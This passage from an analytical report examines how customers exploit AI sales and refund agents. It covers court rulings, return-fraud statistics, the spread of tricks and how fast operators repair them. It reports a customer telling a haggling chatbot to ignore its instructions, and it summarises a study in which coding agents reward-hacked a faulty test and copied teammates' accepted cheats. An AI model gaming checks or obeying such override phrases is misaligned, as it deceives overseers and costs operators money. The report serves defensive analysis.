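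Hinojosa wants courts to apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound if it led a reasonable customer to believe that its agent could make the deal. On this view, a standard disclaimer shouldn't release the business from the deal. That would raise L for ordinary-looking discounts, but a customer who spent an hour coaxing a bot into an 80% discount would struggle to show that they reasonably believed it could offer one.

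UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template for national legislation, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system, even when the outcome was unexpected, but UNCITRAL's draft article on unexpected actions limits when the other side may rely on them. In England, the UKJT, a taskforce of legal experts, issued a statement on AI liability in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that a company can be liable for a chatbot's misleading statements if it adopted, authorized or presented them as its own. But CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the consultation did not cover how contracts are formed, the issue most important to the British shop owner.

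A Chinese ruling went further in the company's favor. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to hold the developer to the promise, because an AI can't make legally binding declarations of its own and the developer hadn't authorized it to speak for the company. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026 and says it is final. The ruling may not help a shop much, since a shop that gives its agent a refund tool has authorized the agent to hand out money.

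Giving an agent such a tool also shifts the need to sue from the customer to the owner. The British customer would have had to sue to get the discount, but if the agent had already paid, the owner would have had to sue to get the money back. Suing over a $38 refund would cost far more than it recovered, so for small refunds L is the full amount, whatever the courts decide about promises. Abuse is also harder to prove, because a false story about spoiled fruit reads the same as a true one, whereas an hour of coaxing shows up in the chat log.

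Publicity can cost an operator more than the law does. UCDA thinks bad press led the BMW dealer to honor an offer it didn't owe. Honoring it cost the dealer about C$7,000 more than the C$20,000 it had been willing to pay. That pressure works mainly for customers who appear to have been wronged. The $1 Tahoe also attracted plenty of attention, but the dealer didn't deliver the car. Insurance covers only part of the risk. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that Lloyd's of London has offered cover since May 2025 for court claims by people harmed by a faulty AI product. A refund that an exploiter has already collected wouldn't normally lead to such a claim.

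### Chatbots that negotiate down to a floor

Some sellers invite customers to haggle with a chatbot. By July 2024, Nibble, a London startup, had sold its chatbot to more than 200 sellers of goods such as furniture and car parts. That month George McGowan, a software engineer, used it to buy a mattress. He first told the bot to ignore its instructions and sell him the mattress for £500. It refused, but he eventually paid £870 instead of £940, according to *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

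McGowan posted about the deal on X, and almost 900 people reposted it. In 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, Nibble cofounder Jamie Ettedgui says a spike of users followed. Some said they had tried to trick the bot, but Ettedgui says nobody succeeded. Users instead compared the discounts they had negotiated. One user, Akshat Giri, got the price down to £862 after hard bargaining, just £8 less than McGowan had paid.

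Giri guessed that the seller sets its prices in ordinary software and uses the language model only for the conversation. Nibble hasn't confirmed this in either article, but it would explain why the results were so close together. With a price floor of this kind, the bot can be friendly and give discounts, but no customer can argue the price below the minimum.

Suppose a mattress has a full price of £940, on which the seller makes £300, and a floor of £862. A customer who buys only because of the discount earns the seller £222 in profit, while one who would have paid full price but haggles costs the seller £78. The discount breaks even when 74% of the people who get it would have paid full price. At £500, the seller would lose £140 on each mattress, whatever the mix of customers.

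McGowan expected people to share guides to getting the best price. With a price floor, even a perfect guide would only bring every haggler down to £862. The seller could no longer charge some customers more than others, but it would still earn £222 on each sale, and the guide's readers would gain little by looking for a better trick.

The equivalent for refunds is a cap on how much the agent can pay without a person's approval. The cap has to apply to the total refunded on an order, or across a customer's recent claims, because an exploiter could otherwise split one large claim into several small ones.

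### Cases that never become public

People make cases public for different reasons. Bakke wanted to make people laugh, the BMW customer felt cheated, and the British owner needed legal advice. Someone who regularly gets money out of a refund agent has good reason to keep quiet or tell only a closed group. A company that has lost money may not want to reveal that its agent is easy to fool, and it may not know about the loss. The public cases therefore include many jokes that cost nothing and many complaints by honest customers, but leave out most of the losses an operator should worry about.

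Failed attempts are missing too, except for those in Fullpath's logs. Collecting more news stories wouldn't fill these gaps. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) appears in a public monitor of AI incidents, but it was added only after the customer had gone to the press. Three known cases would imply about 30 in total if one success in ten became public, or 3,000 if only one in a thousand did, and there is no way to tell from the reports which estimate is closer.

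In a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent in customer service, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. That is far more companies than have appeared in the news. But an agent can fail for many reasons besides exploitation, such as wrong answers or annoyed customers, so the figure doesn't show how many cases of lost money went unreported.

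## Data on how common exploiters are, how fast tricks spread and how fast operators respond

News reports miss most exploiters, but retailers can estimate how many of their returns are fraudulent. Nearly all of their figures cover all returns, whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent approved the refund.

### How common fraudulent returns are

The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) estimates that 9% of returns in the United States are fraudulent. The federation, a trade association, produced the report with Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for online shops. They surveyed 358 e-commerce professionals at merchants with at least $500 million in revenue and asked roughly what percentage of their returns were fraudulent, excluding wardrobing (using an item and then returning it) and bracketing (ordering several versions to keep one). The 9% is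 the average estimate from merchants that track such fraud.

With 9% exploiters, a generous agent would end up $1,600 worse off per 1,000 claims than a strict one in the first refund example, where g is $2 and L is $38. In the $20 T-shirt example, where g is $10, it would end up $7,300 better off. An agent that also handles ordinary purchases would meet exploiters less often. The merchants expected customers to return 15.8% of sales, so if fraudulent returns are worth about as much as other returns, fraud affects roughly 1.4% of sales.

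Estimates from other years vary widely.

| Year | Fraudulent share of returns | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5.5% | Holiday season |
| 2015 | 3.5% | Holiday season |
| 2023 | 14% | Whole year |
| 2024 | 15% | Whole year, fraud and abuse together |
| 2025 | 9% | Whole year, without wardrobing |

The first two figures come from the federation's surveys, as Fortune (2014) and Fortune (2015) reported. For 2023, Retail TouchPoints cites the federation's figures of $101 billion lost to fraud out of $743 billion in returns. The 2024 estimate of $103 billion comes from Appriss Retail (2024), which sells technology against return fraud. The drop to 9% may just reflect the narrower definition. Even the federation's own figures for the 2014 holiday season are inconsistent. In 2014 it expected holiday fraud to cost $3.8 billion. A year later it expected $2.2 billion and described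 this as a 15% increase, which would put the 2014 figure at $1.9 billion.

Button, Cross and colleagues found no estimate of refund fraud in Britain for *Return to sender*, the Portsmouth study of fraud forums. They applied rates from industry reports to British online sales and got estimates ranging from £317 million to £5.76 billion a year. AML Intelligence used the top of that range in its headline, *Refund fraud could be costing UK retailers over £5 billion a year*.

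Companies that sell fraud prevention produce many of these numbers, and large numbers help their sales. Home of Direct Commerce's *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* describes an analysis by ReBound Returns, one such company. The article calls the £29 million only "potentially fraudulent". That is £29 per returned order. If those orders averaged £100, 29% of their value would be suspect, which seems too high unless many flagged returns were innocent.

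The federation also surveyed 2,006 consumers who had returned an online purchase in the past year. 18% admitted sending back an empty box, 20% a decoy item and 21% fewer items than they claimed, and 20% admitted tampering with a label. If each admission represents one separate return, there were 79 fraudulent returns per 100 shoppers. Shoppers made about 6.5 returns each, so around 12% of returns would be fraudulent, not far from the merchants' 9%. The agreement may be partly luck, because one return can involve several of these behaviors, and such similar percentages for different kinds of fraud may mean that some people answered carelessly.

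In the same survey, 45% of shoppers thought it acceptable to bend the truth when returning something. If a similar share of users would use a trick, there would be enough willing users for exploiters to make up at least 5% of interactions.

Organized networks account for nearly one in five fraudulent orders, according to Happy Returns chief executive David Sobie, who cites his company's data in the National Retail Federation's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026). If that share applies to the 9%, removing every network would still leave about 7%.

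### Refund claims with AI-made photos

Forter, another fraud-prevention company, is the source of two widely repeated statements about fake photos. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) reports a 15% rise in refund claims with AI-doctored images. *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (Retail Gazette, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Forter was calling AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse. Neither statement shows how common the photos are, and a rare kind of fraud can easily grow faster than a common one. A 15% rise also isn't very fast. If the rise took a year, the number of such refund claims would double in about five years at that rate.

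Individual shops have found few complaints with AI-generated photos. Scott Tannen, who runs the bedding company Boll & Branch, noticed an AI watermark on a photo of torn sheets. A review of recent complaints then turned up a handful of similar images, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026). Digiday reports that the bag maker Bogg sees such claims only a couple of times a month. But both companies could count only the fakes they recognized.

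The interviews by Zhang and colleagues suggest why these photos could spread, though they don't give a rate either. One merchant said that anyone can now produce a fake just by giving an instruction. The trick used to require some skill with editing software, which limited how many readers of a forum post could copy it.

### How fast tricks spread

In late August 2024, people posted videos about a "glitch" at Chase bank. Customers were depositing worthless checks and withdrawing part of the money before the checks bounced, which is an old kind of fraud. *The viral 'Chase bank glitch' is actually a crime* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes many videos over the Labor Day weekend, which began on August 31. Insurance Journal (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bank was investigating thousands of possible cases.

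If one person started this and 2,000 had copied it within a week, the number of people doing it doubled about every 15 hours, faster than in the nine-day example. But a viral video probably doesn't spread by steady doubling. Thousands of people are also a tiny share of the customers at a bank that has tens of millions. For example, 5,000 out of 50 million is one in 10,000, the share at which the contagion model starts.

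The number of people who hear about a trick is a poor guide to how many use it. In *Bank Sues for Check Fraud after ‘Infinite Money Glitch’ Trend*, Nickels, McHugh and McHugh (2024) mention that a video telling viewers the glitch was fraud got more than a million likes in one day.

The bank also knew whose accounts to pursue. Rogelberg (2025), in *JPMorgan is going after even more customers*, reports that by April 2025 the bank had sent more than 1,000 letters asking for repayment and had recovered about $580,000 of the $660,000 it sought in its first four lawsuits. Someone who gets a false $38 refund has much less to fear, so a trick of that kind might attract a larger share of the people who hear about it.

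Nobody seems to have measured how fast refund fraud is growing. Button and colleagues found 23,439 accounts in discussions on two forums and on Telegram, and 2,636 of them had posted at least ten times. On both forums, people started the most threads in 2023, while most of the Telegram posts dated from 2024. This pattern may not reflect growth, because the researchers collected the posts in late 2024, when many older Telegram links no longer worked.

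Their data offer a clue about how fast tricks spread. Many customers on these forums pay a vendor 13–30% of the refund to obtain it for them instead of learning a trick themselves. Fourteen vendors advertised how long a refund from Amazon's British site would take, and the most common estimate was two to three weeks. A client has no success to show anyone until the money arrives. If each client then recruited one more, the number of users would double every two to three weeks. At that rate, their share of interactions would take four to six months to grow from 0.01% to 5%, instead of nine days.

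An AI agent that pays immediately removes this delay. Holding refunds for a few days could therefore slow the copying and give the operator time to check claims. Honest customers would dislike the wait, since 76% of shoppers in the federation's survey preferred an instant refund or exchange.

Forum members are also more skeptical than models of copying usually assume. When someone boasted of an $8,000 refund, another member demanded proof, and a third complained that nobody had given evidence of even one success, despite an offer of $500. Members who demand proof won't try every trick they read about.

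Closing a forum gives operators only temporary relief. Law enforcement took down both forums in February 2025, but one was back online in April. Old tricks can also last. In 2022 and 2023 data from prompt-sharing communities, Shen and colleagues found that some prompts for getting around chatbots' rules stayed in circulation for months.

### How long repairs take

People on the refund forums call a trick "patched" when it no longer works because the retailer has fixed the weakness. How soon this happens depends partly on what the operator has to change.

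A faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows how several kinds of repair compare. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it edited the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about another day and didn't require training a new model.

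| Change | Example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Switching agents off | Chevrolet dealers, 2023 | Within a week |
| Holding money in accounts | Chase, 2024 | One day after the reported fault |
| Editing instructions | GPT-4o, 2025 | Three days after release began |
| Restoring an older model | GPT-4o, 2025 | Five days after release began |
| Tightening refund terms | Five Chinese platforms, 2025 | Four years after the policy began |
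| Releasing a new model | Claude Opus, 2026 | Up to ten weeks between versions |

These times don't all start from a trick's first use, so they don't strictly measure how long repairs took. The Chase figure is based on a September 1 post on X, according to which the fault had occurred the day before and the bank had placed seven-day holds on affected accounts. By September 3, the bank had told Fortune that it had addressed the incident.

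None of the examples involves capping what an agent's tools can grant. Adding a cap means changing a number in ordinary software, so it should take minutes once someone decides to do it. Rogelberg reports that a fault at Bank of Ireland in August 2023 let customers transfer up to €1,000 to other accounts even if they didn't have the money. The bank still had a problem, but the limit restricted how much it could lose on each transfer.

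New versions of Claude Opus came out about ten weeks apart on average. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in early 2026 to Opus 5.5 by November, with three versions in between. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about as often, making five major updates in just under a year.

### Whether copying outruns model updates

In the contagion model, a trick reaches 5% of interactions after nine doublings, which happens within ten weeks if the number of people using it doubles at least every eight days or so. A trick that spreads as fast as the Chase videos would therefore reach 5% before a model update, but one that makes each new user wait two or three weeks for a refund would not.

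That comparison makes model updates look better than they are. A developer can fix only the tricks it knows about before training ends, and a new model doesn't necessarily resist old tricks, as GPT-5's poor results on the customer service benchmark showed. Restoring an older model is fast but doesn't help if the trick also worked on that model.

Once an operator knows about a trick, it can impose limits, holds or shutdowns within hours or days, so the trick usually shouldn't spread faster than the operator can respond. Discovering the trick may take longer than stopping it. In one of Chase's lawsuits, a $73,000 check bounced six days after someone deposited it, and by then the money was gone. A shop that refunds spoiled fruit without asking for it back gets no comparable sign that a claim was false.

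The faster repairs also burden honest customers. Return fees are a well-documented example. In the federation's survey, 72% of merchants had introduced at least one in the past year. Among merchants with fees, 42% reported less return fraud and 44% reported more, while 47% reported more complaints and 37% reported losing customers. These are merchants' impressions, but they give little reason to think that restricting all customers stops exploiters.

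Demanding proof has similar drawbacks. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that they ask for videos from several angles, which are harder to fake than a photo. But one merchant said customers mostly refuse to film themselves opening a parcel, and an honest buyer may have thrown away the fruit by the time the shop asks.

Checking only suspicious claims spares more people. Sobie recommends this approach, which his company sells, and 85% of merchants in the federation's survey already use AI to look for return fraud, but only 45% called it effective. Part of the difficulty is that when fraud is rare, false alarms can outnumber the fakes caught. Suppose 1% of photos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real ones. In 10,000 claims, it flags 90 fakes and 495 real photos, so about 85% of flagged customers are honest. Roggio expects such tools to become less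 reliable as image generators improve, and points out that a policy that costs $100,000 and prevents $30,000 of fraud makes no sense.

### Whether publicity speeds up repair

When a trick spreads widely, the operator hears about it too, so posting a trick may shorten the time it works. Fullpath noticed the crowd of users at its Chevrolet chatbots, and Chase responded within days of the videos.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 interactions a day, and its operator notices a trick once it makes up 1% of them. If the number of users doubles daily and the repair takes two more days, people will use the trick about 57 times before it stops working. If the repair takes seven days, they will use it about 1,200 times. If a small group uses another trick five times a day and nobody notices, they will use it about 1,800 times in a year.

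In this example, the quiet trick costs the operator more than the viral one, even if the repair is slow. But the quiet trick affects only 0.5% of interactions, well below the 5% break-even share, so generosity stays profitable throughout. The viral trick affects more than 5% of interactions if the repair takes a week.

Refund vendors have good reason to prefer the quiet kind, although some sell training manuals anyway.

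The evidence that publicity speeds up repair is weak, because almost all the cases with known dates are public. To measure the effect, researchers would need operators' records of tricks that never became public.

### When AI agents copy each other

Tricks could spread much faster if customers' own AI agents passed them on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that write software copy one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

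When they worked alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a further experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat produced most of the increase in cheating.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
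|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna was high even without a cheat to copy, probably because the agents had read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone greatly increased cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

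A paid refund resembles the "accepted" label, since it shows other agents that a trick works. But refusing the trick may not stop them from trying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. When the record added that an audit had overturned an acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An operator might get a similar effect by taking back improper refunds, if other customers' agents found out.

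Filters that look for known wording might not help much either. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea spread rather than the text.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after it was planted to 30% three rounds later. At the same rate of growth, a trick would need about 15 rounds to go from 0.01% to 5%. If shopping agents saw each other's work every hour, that would take less than a day. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the result, particularly because some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had.

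The cheating did not always persist. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

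All of these agents wrote code in teams, while customers' agents work for different people and normally don't see each other's conversations. But a company that runs shopping assistants for millions of customers could give them a shared memory of what worked. Some customers might also tell their agents to get whatever they can, whereas Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat.

A cap on refunds works the same way whether a person or a program makes the claim. But if agents spread a trick within hours, an operator who relies on staff to notice the problem and lower the cap could act too late. Software could lower the cap automatically when claims jump, though it would also do so when a batch of fruit had really spoiled and the claims were honest.
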